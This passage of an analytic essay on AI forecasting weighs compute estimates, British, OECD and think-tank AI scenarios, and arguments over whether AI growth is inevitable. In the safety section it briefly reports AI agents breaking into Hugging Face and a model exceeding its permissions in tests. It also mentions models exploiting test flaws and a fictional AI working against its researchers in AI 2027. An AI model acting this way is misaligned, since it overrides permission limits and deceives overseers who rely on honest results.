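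Collecting more estimates would not remove such an error if analysts use similar methods. They often work backwards from a model's price, speed and likely hardware. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic trained some of its Opus models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he cut his estimate of the hardware to half and his estimate of the operations to about a quarter. He cut the operations further because he now assumed that the chips used 16-bit numbers, which they process more slowly than 8-bit ones. His figures are guesses, but they show that an analyst can get the hardware roughly right and still be far off on the number of operations.

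Farmer and Lafond calculate their error bands for technological trends as if past costs were known, so the bands do not cover errors in the past data. Such errors also affect counts of large models. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, starting from xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. If its data wrongly placed any Claude models above that line, the projection started too high.

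Forecasters should not simply apply Anthropic's correction to other companies. Anthropic cannot see their figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If that is right, outside estimates for other developers may be closer to the truth than those for Anthropic.

Estimates of installed compute are also indirect, but they have better evidence behind them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* works from chip volumes, revenues and prices, using company earnings, analysts' estimates and media reports. Outsiders can check the number of chips against the seller's revenue. There is no similar public record of how many operations went into a model unless the developer discloses it, so someone forecasting training compute usually has to guess the current figure.

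### Each part by horizon

The table applies the tests to each part of compute growth. "Predetermined" here means the outcome holds unless a conflict stops exports from Taiwan or something equally drastic happens.

| Part | Over one to two years | To 2030 | Ground | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips ordered and packaging capacity | A rise in output over the next year is predetermined; the second year is less certain | Open | Production lines already built or on order, and unmet demand | Mass cancellation of orders, or a conflict around Taiwan |
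| Data centres under construction | Most will open, though some will be late | Open, because many later sites are only plans | Building times of several years and money already spent | Owners halting work, or a lack of power |
| Power and grid connections | The supply of new transformers is close to predetermined | Open | Waits of more than three years for equipment | Power from off the grid, or more local restrictions |
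| Capital committed | Signed contracts are firm; budgets are open | Open | Contracts, current revenues and spending plans | Investors losing confidence that AI will earn enough |
| Total installed compute | An increase is predetermined; its size is open | An increase is close to predetermined; its size is open by a factor of ten or more | Chips already installed and those on order | For the increase, a long halt in chip production while owners retire old chips |
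| Training compute of the largest model | Open | Open | Developers choose how to divide their chips, and few publish the result | Regular disclosures by several developers that showed a steady trend and a reason for it to last |

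## What AI scenario reports treat as settled and as open

Anyone writing AI scenarios has to sort other driving forces besides compute, including what AI systems will be able to do, what they will cost, how many people will use them and how safe they will be. A health department, for example, needs to know these things more than it needs a count of chips. Since 2023 several public bodies and research groups have published scenarios on these questions, most of them reaching to about 2030. These reports usually list critical uncertainties but not predetermined elements, so a reader has to infer what they treat as settled from what stays the same in every scenario. Something may stay the same only because nobody thought to vary it, so it needs checking against evidence.

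### The British scenarios of 2023 and 2026

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote its first AI scenarios in a hurry in 2023, for that November's AI Safety Summit. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) started from five critical uncertainties: how capable AI would become, who would own it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how countries would get on. Each had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that seemed incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

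The government did not publish this set until April 2025, and had replaced it by June 2026. The replacement, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), has six critical uncertainties. It separates labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different question from what AI does to jobs. For example, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks in both "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", but firms in the first scenario keep people involved and create many new jobs, while firms in the second replace a large share of their office workers.

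GO-Science also moved limits on inputs, such as shortages of compute and data, from the uncertainty about ownership to the one about capability. This makes sense for training, since a developer without enough chips will build weaker models. But chips also limit how many people can use a finished model, and GO-Science accepts that this may be a significant constraint in many futures. A team that treats compute only as a limit on capability could easily miss a future with very capable AI and too few chips to run it widely.

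An annex compares the old scenarios with the new. "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn", because GO-Science now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. "AI Wild West" became "Open Frontier", and its capability score fell from 3 to 1 on a five-point scale. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" became "Transformation Economy", and its adoption score rose from 3 to 5 because many more firms would have to use AI before job losses became widespread. GO-Science merged two scenarios about dangerous advanced systems into "Take-Off". The scores are rough. The annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access to AI, but the scenario itself gives it a 3.

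### What stays the same in the 2026 set

GO-Science scores its scenarios on several scales, and anything true at both ends of a scale is true in every scenario. At the lowest score for capability, AI systems in 2030 are still substantially more capable than those of mid-2026. At the lowest score for adoption, people and businesses still use AI regularly. Some people misuse AI even at the best score for security, and countries compete over it even at the best score for cooperation.

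All five scenarios also include about two more years of rapid progress, since even in the two where progress slows, it does so only after 2028. Data centres already under construction give this some support, because they will keep adding compute until about 2028, but more compute does not guarantee better models.

GO-Science lists themes that recur in most or all of its scenarios, which it says indicate general trends rather than exact estimates. Capabilities keep rising, adoption keeps growing at varying speeds, and a few large companies continue to control the most advanced AI. The last theme is not really constant, because in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete at the frontier and access gets the highest possible score. The 2023 report was more careful and said that a few companies would probably dominate for the next few years, but that this might change later.

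The evidence supports the earlier wording. GO-Science expects the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which keeps most newcomers out. But it reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match the best closed models after about three months. Concentration among the leading developers is therefore close to predetermined over a year or two but uncertain by 2030. GO-Science seems to recognise this, since it advises users to consider what would happen if something they expect to continue stopped, and gives the big technology companies' place at the frontier as its example.

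Users of a scenario set can also change what it treats as settled. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set and treated high capability as a baseline, because it thought the important question was how the UK would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and left out the two scenarios in which progress slows. Even if the department is right about which question matters more, that is not evidence that advanced AI will arrive by 2030. The department also lost a useful test by omitting Slow Burn, in which public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare, and worries about reliability and legal liability hold back adoption generally. A hospital plan that counts on AI to save staff time should be tested against those conditions.

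### The plateau that only the OECD kept

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), published four months before GO-Science's report, treats rising capability as open rather than settled. In the four scenarios of this working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. GO-Science's three levels of capability closely resemble the last three, but it has no equivalent of "Progress Stalls", in which the best systems of 2030 are much like those of 2025, though easier to use and built into more products. GO-Science thanks Hobbs among the experts who reviewed or advised on its report, so isolation alone does not explain the teams' disagreement.

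Hobbs and colleagues had several reasons for including a scenario in which AI progress stalls. Models had improved predictably for years as developers added data and compute, but this was an observed pattern that could end. OpenAI marketed GPT-4.5 as its largest model, yet users did not prefer it to an updated version of a much cheaper one. Training models to reason might improve their mathematics and code but not their other work. Hobbs and colleagues also drew a comparison with passenger aircraft, whose speed rose sharply between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. They still thought developers would probably find at least some improvements, and concluded that the evidence they had collected up to October 2025 could not rule out any of the four scenarios.

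The evidence to December 2026 favours GO-Science. The most useful figures come from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. It gives models software tasks and records how long skilled people need for each one. A model's task length is the human working time for tasks at which it succeeds half the time. Hobbs and colleagues started from a task length of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months, then varied the doubling time. Their cut-off of one month is 43,830 minutes, which counts all 24 hours of each day as working time, so a 24-day task on their scale is more than three months of full-time work.

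METR's figure had reached 12 hours by February 2026, according to GO-Science. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR now estimates the figure has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. The last column of the table extends that trend from February 2026.

| OECD scenario | Task length in mid-2030 | Eight-hour working days | When the 129-day trend gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 4 hours | Half a day | Already passed |
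| Progress Slows | 2 days (48 hours) | 6 | October 2026 |
| Progress Continues | 24 days (576 hours) | 72 | Early 2028 |
| Progress Accelerates | Over a month (730 hours) | Over 91 | Spring 2028 or later |

Hobbs and colleagues set the level at which progress would stall at about twice their starting figure. That level was out of date from the beginning, since they report in the same paper that GPT-5 could already manage tasks of 217 minutes (3.6 hours). On their assumptions, even the accelerating scenario would have reached only about 3.5 hours by February 2026, less than a third of what METR measured.

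METR's figures are uncertain, but not by enough to reconcile them with the stall scenario. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) estimates that errors in the human working times may have inflated the best models' task lengths, and that correcting them might lower the figures by about 30%. METR could not rule out a reduction of 60%, but even that would leave 4.8 hours. Metavert adds that reviewers judged illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, because the model had exploited a flaw in the test.

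Nobody can yet check the October 2026 date in the table. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it lacks the capacity to measure every release, and as of October it had published no task length for several newer models. Scores on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, provide a second check. Hobbs and colleagues report that AI systems solved 2% of its problems in 2024 and 20% in 2025. By September 2026 models had reached 94%.

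Progress could still stall at the level of December 2026. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau, and nothing since has ruled this out. But a planner writing such a scenario now has to start from a much higher level. An existing model does not become less capable, so the best level reached so far is the minimum for 2030, as long as the developer keeps the model and lets people use it. The same reasoning applies to Slow Burn, in which AI systems in 2030 handle software tasks that would take an experienced person days. The METR trend suggests that the best models were already close to this by late 2026.

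### AI 2027 and the Centre for Future Generations

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, tells one story month by month until autumn 2027, then splits into two endings. In early 2026, AI systems at an invented American company called OpenBrain make its progress on algorithms 50% faster, and by spring 2027 about four times as fast. China is close behind, partly because it has stolen one of OpenBrain's models. Then researchers find signs that the newest system is working against them, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee decides to keep using it, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and rebuilds its systems so that people can follow their reasoning, and humans stay in control.

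*AI 2027* branches on a single human decision, and nearly everything else in it happens in both endings: the growth of compute, the AI systems that speed up AI research, the race with China, the weak security and the dangerous system itself. Kokotajlo and colleagues offered this shared part as a best guess and did not claim that it was predetermined. It includes a theft in a particular month, which nobody could have inferred from what was known in 2025. A long chain of events is also much less likely than any one of its steps. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is only about 35%. Readers who treat the shared part as settled and argue only about the endings overlook most of the uncertainty.

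*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios with two endings each. They differ mainly on whether AI research by AI systems leads to rapid progress or gives way to a plateau, and on whether one dominant actor or several competing ones control advanced AI. The think tank considers social change settled, writing that it is "baked into existing technical capabilities" and that there is no business-as-usual scenario.

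This claim is weaker than it sounds, because an existing model can change working life only if employers use it. In one ending of the scenario "Plateau", they do so slowly enough for most people to adapt, and by 2029 people increasingly regard AI as just another tool. This is still a change from 2025, but much milder than a reader would expect from the warning.

"Plateau" also shows how quickly a dated prediction can fail. In the scenario, a lack of good data and investment has stopped companies from training ever-larger models by late 2026, and progress has flattened. The large data centres still get built because their owners have already paid for them. The think tank treated compute as settled and capability as open. That was reasonable, but both investment and model capabilities kept growing in 2026.

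The table shows how the four most recent sets treat the same elements.

| | GO-Science (2026) | Hobbs and colleagues | *AI 2027* | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress after 2026 | Settled until about 2028 | Open | Settled | Open |
| A few developers stay in the lead | Expected, but fails in one scenario | Not varied | Settled | Open |
| Whether people keep control of AI | Open | Not varied | Open, and depends on one decision | Open |

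### Capability: a clear direction and an uncertain speed

AI scenario reports agree much more about the direction of capability than about its speed. Even the direction needs some care, because "capability" covers abilities that improve at very different rates. Hobbs and colleagues estimate how quickly the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles in seven fields, including 2.5 months for science questions, 7 months for software and 20 months for self-driving. Over five years, those rates would make the longest software task AI can complete about 380 times longer, and the longest drive 8 times longer. The main OECD scenarios assume that such differences persist. Eight variants relax that assumption, including one in which AI becomes very good at digital work but remains poor at physical tasks.

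In the "Progress Accelerates" scenario, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a figure that Hobbs and colleagues call relatively arbitrary. They also calculated when AI would reach that scenario's level at other rates, and small changes in the rate moved the date by years.

| Each doubling is faster than the last by | Level reached in |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2027 |
| 10% | 2030 |
| 3% | 2034 |
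| 0% | 2037 |

If the first doubling in task length takes seven months and each later one takes nine-tenths as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 70 months. The calculation therefore implies that task length would become infinite within six years. That is implausible, so the method can illustrate an acceleration but cannot predict when it will happen.

GO-Science gives inconsistent figures for how fast task length is growing. It reports a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling about every three months. But its evidence annex uses the older figure of seven months, at which 4 minutes would have grown to only about 40. Comparing two end points exaggerates the speed if the first model was unusually weak or the last unusually strong, so METR's estimate of 129 days, which uses all the models since 2023, is safer.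 METR also checked its method in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) by measuring 14 models again on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error.

Progress may also have sped up in pretraining, the earlier stage of development in which a model learns to predict text. After OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how far off the predictions are, in November 2026, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. This counts against one of the main reasons for expecting a stall, and it is the kind of break that *AI 2027* describes. However, the figures do not show how much of the acceleration came from AI systems doing research, and they cover only one company's models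 predicting that company's own code. Hobbs and colleagues had also warned that better prediction might one day stop leading to more useful models.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have a proven record on other subjects, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, yet the FrontierMath score he predicted for the end of the year, 32%, was about a third of what models had reached by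 September.

A more recent forecast failed even faster. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that by the end of the decade models could complete tasks about 30 minutes long without writing down any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released later that year, probably manages 15 to 40 minutes, though it did too well on their tests for a precise measurement.

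These results are a good reason to widen the upper end of a scenario set, but not to raise every forecast by the same amount. The forecasts that Todd scored all covered the same 18 months, so one unexpected acceleration could have made most of them wrong together. Planners who raise every forecast could overcorrect, as American electricity forecasters did. They can treat some increase in capability between 2025 and 2030 as predetermined, since capability has already passed its 2025 level. How much further it will rise by 2030 is a critical uncertainty.

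### Cost: cheaper for the same work

Planners can also rely on the cost of AI falling, provided they hold performance fixed. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Hobbs and colleagues cite a similar independent figure, that running a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 became 280 times cheaper between 2022 and 2024, or about 17 times cheaper each year.

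The rate at which AI gets cheaper varies a lot from case to case. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold drop. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months. A company can count on today's AI being cheaper to run in two years, but it should not put a precise figure in its budget.

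GO-Science treats the price of the best available model as open. At one end of its scale, everyone can afford the newest systems, and at the other, high costs and restricted releases keep the public from using them. OpenAI charged $150 for a million tokens (words or parts of words) of GPT-4.5's output when it charged $10 for GPT-4o's, and later went back to $10 with GPT-5. A hospital can therefore plan on falling costs if it needs only the performance of 2026, but not if it must always have the newest model.

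Total spending can rise while the cost of each task falls. If a task becomes 13 times cheaper and a company has AI do it 20 times as often, its bill goes up by about half. Some of GO-Science's scenarios depend on the further assumption that AI becomes much cheaper than a person for the same job. Falling running costs help, but a firm also has to pay for checking the work, correcting mistakes and reorganising its staff, which the price trends do not include.

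### Adoption: more users, used in unknown ways

AI use grows in all of GO-Science's scenarios. Even the lowest score allows for widespread use in 2030, because so many people already use AI. ChatGPT alone grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025.

GO-Science reports that the number of ChatGPT users had been doubling every seven months. At that pace, it would grow from 800 million in October 2025 to more than the world population of about 8.2 billion within two years. Growth therefore has to slow before the end of 2027, and all scenarios that reach to 2030 should include this slowdown. What people use AI for, and how often, can keep changing long after that.

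Businesses could use AI much more than they do now. GO-Science estimates that about one in four firms use AI in 2026, and that fewer than a third of employees in those firms use it. Its scenarios differ mainly in how fast business adoption grows. In Slow Burn, firms take up AI about as fast as they took up electricity in the early twentieth century. In Augmented Growth, they take it up as fast as people bought smartphones in the 2010s, and about half of businesses use it by 2030. In Transformation Economy, the pace is unprecedented.

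For many decisions, the number of users matters less than how much they let AI do alone. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, looked at more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to other software. It found that new finance tools increasingly let AI carry out transactions instead of only reading and analysing data. But a bank can withdraw this power within a day, so this kind of adoption has little inertia. GO-Science accepts that public trust could become one of the most important influences on it. GO-Science also leaves out any new UK policy, although the government could speed up or slow adoption.

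Higher capability does not guarantee more adoption. GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI will be adopted more widely, since more reliable systems have more uses, but admits that laws, costs or habits could keep adoption low. The 2023 team discarded combinations that looked incoherent. A team that did this too confidently would rule out a future in which AI is highly capable but few organisations let it do much.

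### Why safety, jobs and cooperation stay open

Planners can be fairly sure of the direction in which capability, cost and adoption will move, though they argue about the speed, but they cannot be sure of the direction for safety, jobs and international cooperation. GO-Science's annex on the evidence shows why, as it sets out how each uncertainty might affect the others and describes many opposing effects. For example, open-weight models are harder for authorities to monitor, and users can remove their safeguards, but outside researchers can also examine them and find faults that the developer missed.

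Measures of safety can change greatly from one model to the next. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so 48% of the time and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The improvement is large, but the evidence is one test that the developer designed in response to one incident. GPT-6 Astra can also work without written reasoning, which gives the people who monitor it less to read and makes it harder to check, even though it behaved better on this test.

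GO-Science says there is no known method for making sure that a model reliably does what its operators intend. It adds that spending on capabilities may be more than 100 times spending on alignment research, which looks for such a method. Nothing already under way determines when researchers will find one, and attackers adapt to each new defence. Planners can safely assume that some misuse will continue, but they have no comparable basis for saying whether AI will be safer in 2030 than in 2026.

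The effect on jobs depends on how customers and employers respond. GO-Science cites an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, and 70% in the UK, are exposed to AI, meaning AI could do or help with some of the work. Exposure does not show whether a job will disappear. Suppose AI doubles each translator's output and prices fall. The industry then needs a quarter fewer translators if customers order 50% more translation, but a quarter more if they order 150% more. Hiring for entry-level and exposed jobs has slowed, but GO-Science found little firm evidence that AI was the cause.

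Better safety could even lead to job losses. GO-Science points out that organisations give secure systems more freedom and need fewer people to supervise them. A planner therefore cannot infer labour displacement from capability alone, which is another reason to treat displacement as a separate uncertainty.

Cooperation depends on fewer people than any of the other elements, so it has the least inertia. At the top of GO-Science's scale, countries still compete over AI but agree on common standards and keep supply chains fairly stable. At the bottom, they are divided and in conflict. More capable AI could encourage a race by making a lead more valuable, or give rivals a reason to talk by making an accident more frightening. A handful of governments can change course within weeks, and their past behaviour is a poor guide to how they would act after a serious accident.

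## When an outcome called inevitable depends on a choice

A government can sometimes decide what a small company has to take as given. A bookkeeping firm with twelve employees cannot slow the growth of AI compute, so its owner should plan for more of it. The US government could license large training runs, tax data centres or cap the number of chips a company may operate. Most AI compute goes to the United States, so an American limit would affect the world total. The same law in Britain would hardly change that total, because Europe hosts so little AI compute.

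When planners ask who has the motive and the means to stop an outcome, they have to include their own organisation. The bookkeeper can only estimate whether Washington will act. An American official who calls the growth predetermined has ruled out stopping it without examining that option, and one who calls it uncertain is guessing at her own government's decision.

### Leaving out the client's own choices

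Scenario writers can deal with this by leaving the client's choices out of the scenarios. GO-Science left new UK policy out of its 2026 scenarios so that British officials could test policies against them. If a scenario contained a British licensing law, officials could not use that scenario to compare the future with and without the law.

Other readers have to adjust the five scenarios before using them. A British hospital, for example, cannot make national policy, so it should add that policy as an uncertainty. Ministers may mistake an outcome for inevitable because it happens in all five scenarios, when it may happen only if they do nothing. GO-Science attaches this condition to one of its main findings, that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm "without government intervention".

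Shell's planners similarly ruled out the possibility that oil-consuming countries would seize the producers. An invasion was outside Shell's control, but the US government could choose to order one. According to the OSD Historical Office's *Rising Interests in the Persian Gulf*, an official Pentagon history, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger proposed in October 1973 that the US seize Gulf oil fields. He favoured landing Marines in Abu Dhabi and put the chance of occupying the crucial states at "maybe 10% if diplomacy fails". Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, first called him insane but asked for a plan in early November. In December, British intelligence chiefs reported that a seizure was "the possibility uppermost in American thinking" and that the occupation would have to last ten years, according to released records described in CBS News' *Did Nixon Plot Mideast Invasion?*

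The United States never invaded, partly because it had no combat-ready forces in the area. Shell's planners were right that it wouldn't, but an invasion was more plausible than they assumed. An oil company could reasonably disregard a 10% chance of invasion, which it had no power to change, but Schlesinger had to work out how many troops an occupation would need and how to supply them.

The embargo also depended partly on an American decision. A 1970 US intelligence estimate had called it "almost certain" that renewed Arab–Israeli fighting would interrupt oil shipments. When the war came, Saudi Arabia at first rejected a total embargo. It changed course after President Nixon proposed $2.2 billion in military aid for Israel, to match Soviet supplies to Egypt. Shell had no control over that proposal, but Nixon could have withheld it had he been willing to accept the consequences.

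### The argument from competition

Some certainties last only because powerful people uphold them. Cynthia Selin, writing in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, asks who is invested in such certainties and "how durable is their grip?" Chip makers, AI companies and their investors, for example, all gain from growth in compute, and the US administration wants to stay ahead of China. The case for calling this growth inevitable is that these groups would find it very hard to stop even if they wanted to.

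Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made a careful version of this case in a February 2025 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. Critics of technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change, say that technology only gives people new options. Dafoe replies that military and economic competition forces people to take them. If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or better armed, others can ignore it for a while, but eventually they must adopt it too or lose resources to the first group. Most people never see this pressure directly, because they anticipate it and adapt in advance.

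Dafoe's main example is Japan. By his account, its rulers brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, and Japan gave up firearms for about 200 years. In 1853 Americans arrived in steamships to demand trade, and Japan then began learning Western industry. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that the sea had protected Japan and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had much less freedom.

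The example supports Dafoe on the direction of change but not on its timing. Someone in 1700 who called Japan's rearmament inevitable would have been right, but nobody then alive could have used the forecast. In *Thinking Historically about the Future*, the historian Nils Gilman attributes historical outcomes to a mixture of structural forces, people's choices and accidents. A reply to a reader, apparently also by Gilman, describes technological determinism as largely wrong in the short run and largely correct in the long run, because somebody will almost inevitably exploit what a technology makes possible. It can therefore be safe to predict that somebody will eventually build a technology even when it isn't safe to predict that they will do so by 2030.

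AI developers have far less time than Japan did. They sell in the same markets, and even open-weight models are only months behind the best models, so a company that stopped on its own would soon lose its lead.

Limits are also hard to enforce. Inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than they can detect a better training method. A cap on training compute would slow progress but not freeze capabilities, because more efficient algorithms would let developers build better models with the same compute.

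Some critics object that talk of inevitability discourages citizens from imagining alternatives. Dafoe answers that people who want to change history need to know where the system will resist change, so they can direct their effort where it will last. This is good advice if he is right about the resistance, but otherwise it will discourage efforts that could have worked. Selin's question also applies to Dafoe, since his employer would be subject to any limit. However, he developed the theory as an academic, years before he joined the company.

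### The argument from restraint

Katja Grace gives the fullest reply in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She argues that people leave most possible technologies undeveloped and have often slowed valuable ones for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year. Hardly any country pursues human genetic modification, even though it might make a country more competitive and countries have not explicitly agreed to hold back. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies.

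Grace also thinks economic incentives are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. Restraint is also possible without a world government, since researchers can refuse certain work, companies can agree on when to pause, and governments can restrict the supply of chips. Grace suspects that people dismiss such measures because they treat a temporary delay as no delay.

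Most of her examples are compatible with Dafoe's theory. A country does not lose a war or an export market for lack of a strep vaccine, so competition puts little pressure on it to develop one. Nuclear weapons are a harder test because they offer an obvious military advantage. Governments have prevented most countries from acquiring them, but most of the states that built them still have them. This history is stronger evidence that governments can delay a technology and limit its spread than that they can abstain from it permanently.

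Nobody can say how often restraint succeeds, because a list of successes leaves out the failures, and technologies that people chose not to build leave few records. Maas, in *No True Scotland*, adds cases of premodern societies that took surprising technological paths, and argues that the viable paths are "broader and more numerous than we'd naively assume". *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), goes further and concludes from past restraint that an outcome called "inevitable" is a choice and not a physical law. But examples from other fields show only that restraint is possible somewhere. The essay concedes that its analogies are imperfect and doubts that pausing all frontier AI development is feasible.

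Restraint is easier with AI in one respect, because a regulator would have to reach only a few companies. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print their finest circuits. That concentration could last for years, but if governments used it to restrict supply, other countries would have more reason to build their own factories, so the argument from competition becomes stronger over ten years or more.

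### What the companies said in 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said that AI development needed to slow down, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the dangers. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow their own progress at any time. But competition, profit and opposition from President Trump stood in the way. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, though OpenAI said it would not go public that year.

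The companies therefore wanted to slow down together. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and that Amodei wanted the US government to waive antitrust law so that companies could coordinate. Within days, customers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the four had coordinated to slow AI, potentially harming paid subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

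Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. They may be right about the motive, since an agreement among rivals to do less can protect profits as well as the public. But the dispute shows that the competition Dafoe describes depends partly on law. Antitrust rules make it risky for firms to agree on restraint, and a government can change those rules or impose its own limit on every firm.

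### Two proposals that are not in force

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The news site Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028.

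Al Jazeera reported that on November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. The call is not binding, and even if governments met the deadline, they would still have to put the framework into practice.

The two proposals show that politicians think they could decide the pace of AI, but not that governments can limit it, because no government has yet tried to enforce either one. The bookkeeper can ignore the SAFE AI Act when planning for 2027, but in a plan that reaches to 2030, she should treat an American limit on AI as uncertain. For a member of Congress, such a limit is also a choice, because he or she has to decide whether to support it.

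### How a forecast can change the outcome

Calling an outcome inevitable can help bring it about. Investors who expect compute to grow pay for chips and data centres, and utilities that expect the same build power stations, which removes one obstacle to that growth. Governments can also start a race by convincing each other that one is inevitable.

Suppose two countries must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to slow AI development or race ahead. The table shows how much each choice is worth to a country, in invented units.

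| | The other country slows | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the other country slows, the expected values are:

slow = 3 × p

race = 2 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

Slowing is better when p is above 0.5. If each government's advisers put p at 0.1, racing is worth 1.1 and slowing 0.3, so both countries race and the advisers appear to have been right. If they had put p at 0.7, slowing would have been worth 2.1 and racing 1.7, and both countries would have slowed.

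The countries' beliefs about each other matter only because each does best when both slow down. If racing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, racing would have an expected value of 1 + 3p, which is always higher than the 3p from slowing down. Both countries would then race whatever they believed about each other, unless a penalty lowered the payoff from racing by more than 1. A government can impose that penalty on companies within its borders, but no authority can easily impose it on the United States and China.

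Dafoe and Grace disagree partly about which of these situations AI resembles. Dafoe's theory fits the second, in which a lead is worth so much that nobody will give it up. Grace points out that a machine likely to destroy its makers is worth nothing to them, however far ahead it puts them. Convincing evidence of danger would lower the value of being the only one to race, and so bring the world closer to the first situation. If the September statements were sincere, the heads of several companies already thought they were in that situation.

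A warning can therefore help prevent what it describes, but it can also backfire or fail. A government told that AI will give its rival a decisive advantage may race harder. In the spring and summer of 1973, Saudi leaders warned that they would restrict oil exports unless Arabs and Israelis moved towards a settlement. They did not want to carry out the threat, but American officials did too little to make it unnecessary.

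Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong by accident. In the Pacific Northwest, power plants built to meet the forecast demand pushed up electricity rates, and the higher rates kept demand below the forecasts.

When people heed a warning and prevent the outcome, the warning looks like a failed forecast afterwards. If the consuming governments had acted on Shell's advice and cut their oil use early in 1973, the price might have risen much less, and people might now remember the planners as alarmists. Planners can guard against this by writing down the condition along with the prediction. "Oil prices will rise sharply unless consuming countries reduce demand" would still have been correct if those countries had cut demand, and each government could have seen from it what to do.
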